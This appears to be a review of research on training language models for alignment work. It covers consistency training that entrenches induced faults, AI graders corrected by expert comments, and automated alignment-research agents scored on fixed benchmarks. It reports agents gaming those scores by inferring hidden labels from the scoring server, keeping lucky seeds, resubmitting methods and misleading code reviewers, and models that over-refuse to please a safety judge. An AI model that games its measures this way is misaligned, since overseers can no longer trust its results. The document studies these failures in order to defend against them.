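The measure needs true labels, although the paper lists it as needing none. Training can run without them, but detecting the collapse step requires an answer key, because the paper's formula for reward accuracy compares each vote-based reward with the reward from the true answer.

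Some signs of collapse can be checked without an answer key, but they are less reliable. Ye and colleagues counted the different final answers in each batch and saw the number shrink as accuracy fell. Ding's balanced network would have passed this check, though, and He and colleagues' runs on 32 problems showed that unanimous votes are not a dependable sign either.

A developer could run such a trial on finished research projects whose results are known. A model that collapsed quickly there would be a poor candidate for label-free training on anything harder. A model that lasted would be a better candidate, but its successor might not last as long. In two of He and colleagues' comparisons within a model family, the smaller model outlasted the larger one.

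### Stable training can entrench a fault

Preventing collapse doesn't ensure that training improves a model's behaviour. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this on 108 models to which they had given known faults. They worked in three stages:

1. Train an open model, with between 7 and 70 billion weights, to show one fault.
2. Apply a method that makes the model more consistent, without using correct answers.
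3. Measure how often the fault appears before and after.

The study covered models with four kinds of fault. Some had learned reward hacking, for example by writing code that passes only the specific tests it will face. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving risky financial advice, leads to harmful behaviour more widely. A third group relied on spurious correlations, such as treating a mention of ambiance as a clue to a restaurant's rating. The last group was sycophantic, agreeing with users who were wrong.

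Five of the seven methods train the model on its own outputs. Depending on the method, these are the output the model is most confident in, the best of several as judged by another model, answers that stay the same across formats, a revised draft, or an answer with the model's own score attached. The other two methods use pairs of prompts, one with a cue that encourages the fault. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the model to answer both prompts the same way, while activation consistency training (ACT) makes the model's internal activity similar on both.

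| Fault | Runs in which it became less common | Average change, five output-based methods | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% of 175 | −9.1 points | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% of 160 | −1.8 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlations | 50% of 173 | −0.3 | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% of 174 | +4.2 | +18.8 | +10.0 |

The large improvements from ACT and BCT may partly reflect damage to the models, since a model that has lost most of its abilities may also be unable to exploit a test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%, models trained with ACT averaged 28% and those trained with BCT averaged 26%. Models trained with the other five methods averaged about 52%.

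Earlier work had found that ACT and BCT reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute their different results to the starting model. An ordinary model usually gives an honest answer when the prompt has no cue, and training extends that answer to prompts with one. Their sycophantic models often gave sycophantic answers even without the cue, so training extended those answers instead.

### When picking the top score makes things worse

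Africa and Mani also derive a condition for methods that generate several outputs and keep the one with the highest score. Let η(*s*) be the probability that an output with score *s* shows the fault:

- If η never falls as the score rises, picking the top output makes the fault at least as common as in an ordinary output, and a larger choice never reduces it.
- If η never rises with the score, the opposite holds.
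- If η is flat, picking the top output makes no difference.

Suppose half of a model's outputs score high and half score low, and a fault appears in 40% of the high-scoring outputs and 20% of the low-scoring ones. An output picked at random has the fault 30% of the time. The best of two outputs comes from the high-scoring half 75% of the time, so 35% of outputs selected this way have the fault. Selecting the best of four raises this to almost 39%. Before training, a developer can have someone check a sample of high- and low-scoring outputs to see whether the fault is more common in the high-scoring ones.

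The condition explains little of what happened in the experiments. In most of the cases examined, the fault was about equally common at every score, varying by less than 10 percentage points, yet training changed behaviour considerably. Choosing from more outputs didn't have the predicted effect either. In one set of runs with the self-scoring method, keeping the only output the model wrote reduced reward hacking by 22 points, while choosing the best of eight didn't reduce it at all.

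To separate the causes, Africa and Mani trained models on one output per prompt, with no scoring or selection. Reward hacking fell in 70% of these runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from training a model on its own outputs. The experiments do not establish why this helps. One suggestion is that reward hacking is fragile because it takes many forms, while sycophantic answers follow a regular pattern of praise and agreement.

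Sycophancy is a partial exception. It hardly changed on average in the runs without selection (−0.7 points), but rose with four of the five output-based methods. Selection or revision may therefore have contributed, although in direct comparisons the difference was statistically significant for only one method. Even when outputs were picked with a separately trained reward model, sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs.

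Model size also changed the results. In ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models, emergent misalignment fell every time, but reward hacking never fell and rose by an average of 23 points. A developer who had tested only smaller models would have expected reward hacking to fall. Ten runs are too few to establish a trend, but they are a good reason to repeat the tests at the size the developer intends to use.

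All of these faults were deliberately induced, and AI judges scored many of the results, so the percentages may not carry over to ordinary models. Africa and Mani did not test scheming, but they expect it to be a coherent, goal-directed fault. If coherent faults survive this kind of training, as sycophancy did, a scheming model could become more consistent and continue to scheme. None of the repairs for collapse addresses this, because the fault can persist even when training does not collapse.

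### What each repair needs from outside

Some repairs can run without outside information, but a developer needs outside information to tell whether they have worked. The last column shows which classes of research judgement can provide it. The column leaves out judgements that cannot be settled by any available means.

| Repair | Outside information needed | Research judgements for which it exists |
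|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | Trusted answers or grades for each version tested | Checkable by machine or by an expert; settled by events, for past cases |
| Votes from a fixed earlier model | Evidence that its votes are mostly right | Checkable by machine or by an expert; settled by events, for past cases |
| Easier problems first | A measure of difficulty other than the model's own confidence | Checkable by machine or by an expert |
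| Small training sets | Trusted answers, to catch confident mistakes | Checkable by machine or by an expert |
| No updates on the answer | Evidence that agreement goes with correctness | Checkable by machine or by an expert, if the output ends in a short verdict |
| Pooling models to correct confident mistakes | Trusted answers that show whether the models' mistakes differ | Checkable by machine or by an expert |
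| Votes and a proof checker | A formal statement that matches the claim | Checkable by machine, once an expert has confirmed the match |
| Self-verification | A complete list of conditions that the model can check reliably | Checkable by machine |

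## Training a model to plan alignment research against an AI grader

Repairs to label-free training depend on outside information. For research plans, that information has to come from experts, who cannot grade the 100,000 or so outputs of a long training run. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested how well a model can be trained with fewer expert grades. In their method, a weak AI grader supplies the rewards, and an expert keeps correcting the grader through comments.

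### The task and the stand-in expert

The model being trained, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, read a short proposal for alignment research and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. The plan had to be detailed enough to follow exactly, take about a week of full-time work to carry out, and explain what the experiment would reveal. Ye and Benton took the proposals from two AI safety fellowship programmes, using about 300 for training and 60 for testing.

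The grader was also Haiku 4.5, so the model started out learning from its own judgement. The expert was Claude Opus 4.5, a more capable model that stood in for a human researcher. It wrote a detailed report on each plan and then scored the plan from 0 to 100, where 50 is a plan that a median alignment researcher might write.

Ye and Benton trained Haiku directly on the expert's scores to find out how far those scores could rise. After up to about 100,000 graded plans, the average expert score rose by 18 points. They treat this rise as the full gap, so a method that raises the score by 9 points has a PGR of 50%. They ran the same tests on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, which wrote short stories for Claude Opus 4.1 to grade. The full gap there was 39 points.

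### What the weak grader achieves alone

Training on the weak grader's scores closed 39% of the gap for research plans, or about 7 points, before the expert's scores began to fall. For short stories it closed only 8%, or about 3 points. Over-optimisation began within a few hundred steps.

The 39% result shows that a small model's scores for research plans contain useful information, at least as judged by a stronger model. But a developer without an expert would probably do worse. Ye and Benton had the expert score the model every 50 to 100 steps and reported the last version before the decline. A developer who saw only the weak grader's scores would have had no reason to stop there.

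Human experts in machine learning confirmed a gain of this kind in the experiment by Goel and colleagues, where a frozen copy of the model graded research plans using rubrics from published papers. The experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's in 70% of comparisons and rated them 7.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.3 for the original model's plans.

Those plans came from step 100 of training, which Goel and colleagues chose with the help of a stronger model's scores. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have misled the grader. The stronger model also rated later plans as less economical, while the grader rated them as more economical. The human experts saw signs of these problems even at step 100, finding the trained model's plans more feasible in only 36% of comparisons and clearer to carry out in only 44%.

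### What expert grades add

Ye and Benton first tried to improve the grader's instructions. Opus wrote each rubric to help Haiku grade as the expert did, after reading ten plans with both graders' comments. Ye and Benton made ten rubrics this way, compared the resulting scores with the expert's on 960 plans, and averaged the scores of the best three graders. They therefore used very few of the expert's grades to write rubrics, and most to choose among the rubrics and check for over-optimisation.

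They also tried adding worked examples of the expert's grading to the instructions. Finally, they fine-tuned the grader to reproduce the expert's written assessments.

| Method | Gap closed, research plans | Gap closed, short stories |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grader with the expert's instructions | 39% | 8% |
| Rubrics | About 35%, with a thirtieth of the expert grades | Up to 35%, with a fiftieth |
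| The same worked examples for every task | Little or nothing | Little or nothing |
| Separate worked examples for each task | No improvement | About 35%, with about 5,000 grades |
| Fine-tuning on written assessments | 100%, with a tenth | About 80% with as little as a twentieth, 100% with a third |

On research plans, rubrics did no better than the original instructions, and only fine-tuning clearly helped. Fine-tuning needs a large first batch of graded examples, because a small first batch made the grader agree less with the expert in the story experiment. Ye and Benton started with 3,000 graded research plans and added 1,500 after every 250 training steps. Doubling both batch sizes also closed the whole gap.

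Rubrics helped most in the first round. In later rounds of the story experiment, the grader gave nearly full marks to everything, so the scores differed too little to be of much use for training. Choosing the plans on which the two graders disagreed most did not produce better rubrics than choosing plans at random.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) suggests why a written list of criteria is easy to exploit. The researchers trained models to answer medical and science questions and looked for criteria that the grader wrongly marked as met. The grader's most common mistake was to accept an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. A model writing a research plan could exploit this by naming a control condition without explaining what it controls for.

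Criteria can also repeat the question. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *PaperGym* that 12% to 34% of the criteria in earlier datasets of this kind could be inferred from the question alone, so a model could score points on them by paraphrasing the question. Wang and colleagues reduced the share to 3.7% by writing their questions from each paper's goal and background and taking most of the criteria from its method and experiments.

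### Why comments hold up better than scores

In the story experiment, Ye and Benton also trained a grader to predict the expert's scores without the comments. This grader received as much data as the fine-tuned grader that closed the whole gap, yet over-optimisation began within 200 steps of every refresh. Each refresh restored its agreement with the expert on the current stories, but this soon fell again.

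A likely reason is that many rules can fit the same scores. Suppose the expert gives 40 to a plan that is too long and has no baseline. A grader could match that score by learning to penalise only length, and the model would then score higher by writing short plans that still have no baseline. A comment that mentions the missing baseline makes the grader less likely to learn that rule.

The experiment does not isolate this cause. The grader trained on scores produced a number straight away, while the other wrote an assessment first, which may itself have made its grades more reliable.

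A grader trained only on the expert's comments did as well as one trained on both comments and scores. Human experts could therefore leave out the scores, which would make their work easier, since people find it hard to use a 100-point scale consistently.

### Refreshing the grader

Ye and Benton used the expert in two ways. With rubrics, they checked for over-optimisation every 50 steps and refreshed the grader when the expert's scores fell. With fine-tuning, they refreshed it on a fixed schedule. A developer could combine the two:

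1. Have experts comment on a first batch of about 3,000 plans, and fine-tune the grader on the comments.
2. Train the model against the grader for about 50 steps and save a copy.
3. Have experts score about 100 new plans without seeing the grader's scores.
4. If the experts' average has held up, return to step 2.
5. If it has fallen, stop training. Collect comments on about 1,500 recent plans, including ones that the grader overrated.
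6. Fine-tune the grader again on all the comments so far.
7. Resume from a copy saved before the fall, or from the original model, and return to step 2.

Ye and Benton did not test this exact combination. Their main runs continued from the latest version of the model, even after a fall. The advice to go back to an earlier version and keep all the old comments rests mainly on other experiments described below.

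A check of 100 plans can detect a large fall in the average score but not a small one. If scores vary between plans with a standard deviation of 10 points, each average has a standard error of 1 point, and the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The developer could reliably notice a fall of about 3 points, which is a sixth of the gap for research plans. Comparing each new average with the best so far, as well as with the previous one, helps catch a slow decline.

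Ye and Benton found that the point at which over-optimisation began varied a good deal between runs that differed only in their random seed, so training for a fixed number of steps copied from another project does not replace checks.

### What to watch during training

When to stop training depends on the experts' average score, and the grader's agreement with the experts helps explain why that average changes. Training compares plans written for the same proposal by giving each plan an advantage, which is its score minus the average score for its group. The grader therefore needs to rank the plans within each group as the experts do.

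| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 | Plan 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's score | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Expert's advantage | −15 | −5 | +5 | +15 |
| Grader's score | 60 | 62 | 75 | 71 |
| Grader's advantage | −7 | −5 | +8 | +4 |

The grader is 12 points too generous on average, but this does no harm because it cancels out in the advantages. The correlation between the two rows of advantages is 0.83, so the grader mostly pushes the model in the right direction. Ye and Benton calculate this correlation for each proposal and average the results, which takes about 1,000 graded plans to do precisely. For one small training step, they derive the approximation

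change in expert score ≈ η × average of (grader's advantage × expert's score)

where η is a small positive number that depends on the size of the step. The average is positive whenever the grader's advantages and the expert's scores tend to rise together, so training should then improve the model.

This estimate was too optimistic, usually predicting an improvement even when the expert's scores were falling. Ye and Benton suggest that losses are more abrupt than gains because a model can suddenly become incoherent, invent facts or write far too much. In the story experiment, one sharp fall came from responses that grew very long and switched languages. A high correlation can therefore help choose between two similar graders, but it cannot replace checks on the expert's average score.

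Signs that a model is exploiting its grader can include a reward close to its maximum and plans that keep getting longer, neither of which takes an expert to spot. A developer can also have a stronger AI model score the plans between expert checks. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger judge in this way every 20 training steps, at 20 times the cost of the judge that supplied the rewards. On medical questions, the score from the stronger judge peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the training judge rose to 72%.

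A stricter judge could explain the gap between 31% and 72%, but not why one curve fell while the other rose. A judge that was always stricter by the same amount would have given a lower curve of the same shape. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge could also make new mistakes as the model's writing changes, which is a reason to keep some human checks.

They also found that leaving a random 30% to 50% of the criteria out of the reward at each step partly remedied the problem, since it makes it harder for the model to rely on one trick. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 16 to 18 points from its peak with this change and 21.5 points without it.

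Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They have the model answer with the rubric in its instructions, then calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. The likelihoods with and without the rubric move closer together while the model is learning what the rubric asks for. In all four of their runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the point when three stronger judges rated the answers best. But it can only show whether the model is still learning the rubric, so it would miss any fault the rubric doesn't cover.

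A better grader doesn't fix an incomplete rubric. Even when Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model against a strong grader, judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

### Why over-optimisation is hard to undo

Ye and Benton track over-optimisation closely because they found it difficult to reverse, partly because the model's outputs no longer resemble those the grader learned from. In the story experiment, graders given new instructions after 350 steps generally agreed with the expert less than the original graders had at the start. Haiku's over-optimisation on research plans was more sudden, and further refreshes often did little to improve agreement, even with fine-tuning. The first batch of comments may therefore account for much of the gap closed on research plans.

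The model's plans also become less varied. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs the model still produces. If every plan contains the same useless section, a corrected grader will have no plan without it to reward.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared ways to continue training a model after its grader is refreshed. The experiments used a very small language model, with a larger reward model in place of human raters, and refreshed the grader over four rounds. Models that continued from the previous round's version could not recover once they had over-optimised, and their outputs became less varied. Restarting from the original model each round was the most reliable. Training the grader on labels from every round worked better than using only the newest labels or a sample. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds,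 and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

Ye and Benton's story experiment also supports restarting. Retraining the original model with the grader from the second or third round closed the whole gap. Retraining it with the first-round grader, which had seen only the untrained model's stories, did not. The later comments had taught the grader about mistakes that the first batch did not contain. A restart takes more compute but no extra work from the experts.

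### What the grades would cost

If the experts are people, the main constraint is their time. At half an hour per plan, 100,000 grades would take one person 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of full-time work. A tenfold reduction would cut this to 5,000 hours, or just under three years.

Half an hour to read a 1,000-word plan and write a detailed comment is an assumption. Goel and colleagues allowed 45 minutes to compare two plans of up to 750 words, and their 300 comparisons took 225 hours. The researchers who worked for Baig and colleagues spent about ten minutes per proposal, but those proposals were only 200 to 250 words long. Reading and commenting on a 1,000-word plan could easily take longer than either.

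| Expert grades | 10 minutes each | 30 minutes each | 45 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 16,700 hours | 50,000 hours | 75,000 hours |
| 10,000 | 1,700 hours | 5,000 hours | 7,500 hours |
| A check of 100 | 17 hours | 50 hours | 75 hours |

A large developer could afford 5,000 hours, though finding enough qualified people might be harder than paying them. Twenty full-time experts spending half an hour on each plan would need about two weeks for the first 3,000 plans and another week for each refresh of 1,500. That delay might tempt a developer in a hurry to skip a refresh, and over-optimisation is most likely to go unnoticed when that happens.

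### What the expert's scores leave open

Opus trained the grader and also measured the result. If Opus overrates some feature of research plans, the grader would learn the same preference during fine-tuning, the model would learn to exploit it, and the PGR would rise as if the plans had improved. Mahmoud and colleagues reduced this risk by evaluating their models with three judges from different companies, none of which had supplied rewards. A developer could likewise keep one group of human experts out of the training and use them only for evaluation.

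It is also unclear how well Opus represents a human expert. On Baig and colleagues' pairs of safety proposals, Opus 4.5 matched the researchers' choices 54% of the time and Haiku 4.5 56%, both close to chance. Grading a detailed plan may be easier than choosing between proposals, but these results don't suggest that Opus is closer to human judgement than the weak grader it was correcting. The gap may partly reflect differences in what the two models prefer.

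People would also be less consistent than Opus. If their scores varied twice as much, detecting the same fall would take four times as many grades. Their comments would probably be shorter and contradict one another more often. No experiment has yet shown how much of the tenfold saving would remain.

When Ye and Benton continued training past the 18-point gain, the model's outputs lost their variety even with the expert's own scores, so they had to choose by hand where to stop the run. Every percentage in the study depends on that choice. If the model could have gained 25 useful points, the methods that closed "100%" of the gap would have closed 72%. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice.

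The experiment covers research that experts can judge but don't have enough time to grade. In the staged plan, agents would eventually write research plans that people cannot judge well, however much effort they put in. More expert grades would not help with those plans, because an expert who overlooks a flaw passes the mistake on to the AI grader.

Nobody carried out any of Haiku's plans, so we don't know whether the ones with higher scores lead to better experiments. Goel and colleagues didn't carry out their plans either. Running a few plans would be feasible, since each should take about a week. At 40 hours each, 24 plans would take 960 hours, about as long as 1,900 grades. *Scalable Oversight as a Quantitative Rather Than Qualitative Problem* (Shlegeris, 2024) suggests that the best way to train powerful models may be with far fewer and far more expensive labels, and the result of an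 experiment would be such a label.

The developer could run the trained and the untrained model's plans for the same 12 proposals, then ask experts which experiment in each pair they learned more from, without telling them which model had planned it. The experts would have to choose the trained model's experiment in at least ten of the 12 pairs for the result to be unlikely to be chance. A smaller advantage would take more pairs to detect, but a clear preference for the untrained model's experiments would show that the experts had been rewarding plans for the wrong qualities.

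## Letting AI researchers work against a fixed measure

Expert grades are slow and expensive, and an AI grader is unreliable without them. For some alignment problems, a developer needs neither. The developer fixes a measurement in advance, gives AI agents the means to run experiments, and lets them keep whatever raises the score, a process called hill-climbing. Nobody has to pick the best proposal beforehand, because testing a bad one uses only some computing time and the score shows that it failed.

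In 2026, two studies from Anthropic and its fellowship programme had automated alignment researchers (AARs) work against a fixed measure. AARs are AI agents that propose, run and report alignment experiments.

### Nine agents on an open problem

In April, Wen and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on weak-to-strong supervision. The weak teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights, and the strong student was one with 4 billion. The agents had to find a way to train the student to judge which of two chat replies was better, with no labels except the teacher's unreliable ones.

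Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment from which Wen and colleagues had removed the correct labels. The agents shared a forum and a store of code, and they sent the student's predictions to a remote server that returned a PGR. Each started from a different and deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the data. None had a set workflow. In earlier trials, a fixed sequence of steps had made the agents perform worse, because it pushed them into full training runs before they had run a low-compute test of the assumption behind an idea.

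After five days, or 800 agent-hours, the agents' best method had a PGR of 0.97. The search cost about $18,000. The human figure of 0.23 comes from two of the researchers, who spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. The comparison is uneven because the researchers worked far fewer hours and were adjusting existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones.

A high score on one dataset may only show that a method suits that dataset. Wen and colleagues therefore tested two of the agents' methods on mathematics and code, where the student had to judge whether solutions were correct. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about double the human baseline. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. This method relied heavily on the student's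 untrained guesses, which were much weaker on code.

A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, produced a gain of 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise. This is weak evidence either way, because it comes from one trial of one method. Anthropic's summary calls that method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the 0.97 method may never have been tested at that scale. They suspect they drew out the model's preferences too crudely, by asking only for a choice between A and B.

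### A label-free reward inside a labelled loop

Several of the best methods used label-free signals. The method that scored 0.93 worked roughly like this:

1. Find a pattern in the student's internal activity that gives consistent verdicts when the two replies swap places.
2. Use the teacher's labels to decide which end of the pattern means "better", and give more weight to examples where the two sources agree.
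3. Train the student once on the weighted examples.
4. Make small random changes to the student's weights, and move towards the changes that make its verdicts more confident and more consistent under swapping.
5. Repeat with 16 random seeds and average the results.

Step 4 trains the student on a label-free reward, the swap-consistency score, which could in principle make it more certain of its mistakes. But the agents could see the PGR, which depends on the correct labels. If a version of the method had made the student confidently wrong, the PGR would have dropped, and the agent could have shortened that step or abandoned the idea. The labels therefore influenced the choice of every ingredient and setting, even though no step trained on them.

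The experiment therefore shows that a label-free reward can work well when someone with an answer key tunes the method around it. On a hard-to-supervise task, a developer could still run the five steps but would have no PGR to tune them with. Anthropic hopes that methods found on measurable problems will carry over to vaguer ones, such as judging how well a model scopes a research project. But one method did harm on code, even though code is a measurable task, and this is a reason to be cautious about that hope.

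### Ten familiar failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, applied the approach to ten problems that already have public benchmarks. They include deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help. For each failure, the search ran as follows:

1. Four agents survey the literature.
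2. Five AARs running on Claude Opus 4.8 each propose a training method and write it up.
3. A monitor, also Opus 4.8, reads the code and approves or rejects it.
4. The AAR uses the method to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate evaluator scores the trained model on three to five benchmarks and checks its general abilities.
6. The result goes on a shared leaderboard, and the AAR starts again, for up to 48 hours.

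The rules forbade copying the behaviour of a stronger model, so the AARs could not simply train the small model to imitate Claude. The score on each benchmark is

share of gap closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

This has the same form as PGR, with a perfect score as the ceiling. The evaluator combines the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n shares and takes the nth root. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 53%, but the geometric mean is 0. A method that closes 50% of the gap on each benchmark gets 50%, so the agents cannot score well by improving one benchmark and ignoring the others.

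The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the AARs had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Finally, Chen and colleagues tested the models with Petri, an automated auditing tool that they had not used to select any of these methods. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones on almost every failure and at almost every length of conversation.

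The reported methods succeeded, but the check on general abilities could detect only large losses, because a method failed only if it lowered the instruction-following score by more than about 11 to 13 points. The score dropped in all ten runs, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Some runs started from the same model, so they are not fully independent, but such a consistent drop is unlikely to be chance.

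Further progress on the benchmarks also stopped improving the audit results. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different ranks of the leaderboard for two failures, rating behaviour on a scale where 10 is the worst.

| Model | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
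| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all the improvement came between the bottom and the middle. This could be the start of over-optimisation, or the small models may have reached the limit of what 30 minutes of training can do. Four methods per failure are too few to tell these explanations apart.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had at least a year's experience and a paper on one of the failures, and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

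Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was unfair. The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any scores, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and reported the best. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also inflates the result. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers' proposals closed 20% on average, but the agents' best method did only about 20% better than the researchers' best proposal.

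The agents beat the human ideas by getting feedback and trying again. On the four failures where a human idea passed the ability check and scored above zero, the agents needed 8.6 hours of search on average to overtake it. At their average pace, they had tried more than 25 methods by then, so the untested human idea was better than most of what the agents first produced. Researchers with the same feedback might have improved too, but they cost $150 an hour, against about $4 for an agent, and few developers would pay them for 150 attempts.

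Starting the agents from the human ideas did not help. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea to 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups finished at about the same level. The agents in both groups had read the same literature survey, which may already have contained most of what the researchers' ideas could add.

### A weaker model trains a stronger one

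The staged plan requires each agent to help align a more capable successor. Chen and colleagues tried a small version of this by giving Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, saved before most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method, and it had to reduce all ten failures together without making any significantly worse.

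It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used around 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

The result is encouraging, but it comes from an easy case. Sonnet 5 scores nearly as high as Opus 4.8 (156 against 158) on the capability index that Chen and colleagues use. The checkpoint had already received some training on alignment-relevant data. Sonnet 5 was also working to raise the same audit score that the comparison uses, whereas Anthropic's full training has to deal with many problems outside these ten. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a production model would normally go through.

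### How the agents gamed the scores

In the weak-to-strong experiment, agents found patterns in the data that gave away the answers, kept the luckiest of many random seeds, and used the scoring server's responses to work out some of the hidden labels. On the coding task, an agent ran the programs to see whether they worked, which made both the teacher and the student unnecessary. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of this, and the agents found new tricks after each fix. Capping submissions stopped the tricks only when the cap was very low, such as ten across hundreds of hours. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries involved.

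One of the shortcuts was majority voting. An agent noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually right, and told the student to choose it without consulting the teacher. This worked as a way of marking solutions. It was cheating only because the experiment was meant to find out how a student can learn from a weak teacher. The PGR did not measure whether the student had learned from the teacher.

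For the ten failures, Chen and colleagues had Claude models read the record of every attempt, including the agents' reasoning. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer. Some cases involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three of a leaderboard, and none became a reported method.

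Resubmitting a method can distort a leaderboard. If the method's true score is 50 and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of ten submissions will score almost 55 on average.

The 2.4% counts only the cheating the monitors found. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that they found most of it, because plans to cheat still tend to appear in Opus 4.8's reasoning, but warns that this may not hold for future models. The rate also seems to depend on the task. Across 17 models, *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found unprompted reward hacking in 2.9% of attempts at narrow coding tasks and 30.5% of attempts at open-ended research tasks. The studies define cheating differently, but a low rate on benchmark tasks is a poor guide to the rate on tasks with vaguer goals.

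### What each safeguard does

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated test data | Training on the test or reading its answers | Information that leaks through the scores |
| Several measures combined | A trick that works on one benchmark | A trick that works on all of them |
| Methods written down before results | Explanations invented to fit a result | A wrong explanation of a method that works |
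| Code review before training | Forbidden data, or code that differs from its description | Anything the reviewer misses |
| Fresh datasets | Credit for gains that depend on the original data | A shortcut that the new data shares |

Isolation depends on what the agents can send to the evaluator as well as what they can read. In the weak-to-strong experiment they submitted predictions, so they could change one prediction and see whether the score changed. For the ten failures they had to submit a trained model, which rules out that method. The evaluator also kept the held-out data under a separate user account and returned only overall scores.

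Test data that agents never see can also expose gaming after the fact. Each machine-learning task in *BAITBENCH* (2026) contains a planted shortcut that raises the public score but ruins the score on hidden data. A large gap between the two scores shows that the agent took the shortcut.

The evidence for combining several measures is strong. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on only one prompt-injection benchmark, the team's winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others not used for scoring, it closed 2% of the gap in one case and widened it by 12% in the other. Three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark also made almost no difference on the others.

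Writing the method down first stops an agent from making up its reasoning after it sees the result, but it doesn't prevent selection. If an agent makes 150 sincere predictions and one comes true by luck, the write-up of that one will look like foresight. A reader needs to see all 150, and can do so through the leaderboard and the stored write-ups.

Fresh datasets come closest to testing what a developer wants to know, but they become less reliable tests with repeated use. The agents in April could submit as often as they liked, so Wen and colleagues say their test set in effect became a validation set, the data researchers use to choose between methods. Fresh data can also share a flaw with the old data. On mathematics and code, methods that exploited patterns in the data still scored well on test sets meant to differ from the training data. The mathematics test set came from a different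 source, but the code test set contained only harder problems from the same source as the training data. Wen and colleagues recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

### AI graders inside the measure

A fixed measure can still depend on an AI grader. The weak-to-strong score does not, because it compares predictions with stored labels. Some of the benchmarks for the ten failures also use fixed rules, but others use a language model to grade free-form answers. In the Petri audits of the ten reported methods, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both invented the scenarios and judged the resulting conversations.

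How much this matters depends on whether the agents are working to raise the grader's score. For the ten separate failures, Petri was used only at the end, so the agents could not learn its weaknesses. For the early Opus 4.8 checkpoint, the agents were working to raise the Petri score. Sonnet 5 used an AI grader's opinion to choose among its solutions and used each one to change the model's weights, the arrangement most exposed to over-optimisation.

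In two longer runs, Chen and colleagues had 12 agents work for a week to improve a model's Petri score on ten kinds of harm, first with a 32-billion-parameter model and then with a 72-billion-parameter one. The highest score on the smaller model was 48.0, but that version refused harmless requests too often. The best version that passed every check scored 21.6. Excessive refusal was a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections on the smaller model and 84 of the 90 on the larger one.

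The easiest way for a model to look safe to a judge of harmful behaviour is to refuse more requests. Chen and colleagues expected this and added a check for it, which they could not have done for a trick nobody expected. The check itself relied on another AI judgement. Without it, they would have reported more than twice the improvement for a less useful model.

The arrangement also relies heavily on one family of models, since Claude models proposed the methods, approved the code, looked for cheating and judged the audits. If they all fail to recognize some form of deception, an agent could leave it in place and the audit would miss it. Having humans grade a sample of the audit conversations would give some protection.

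### When the agents settle on one idea

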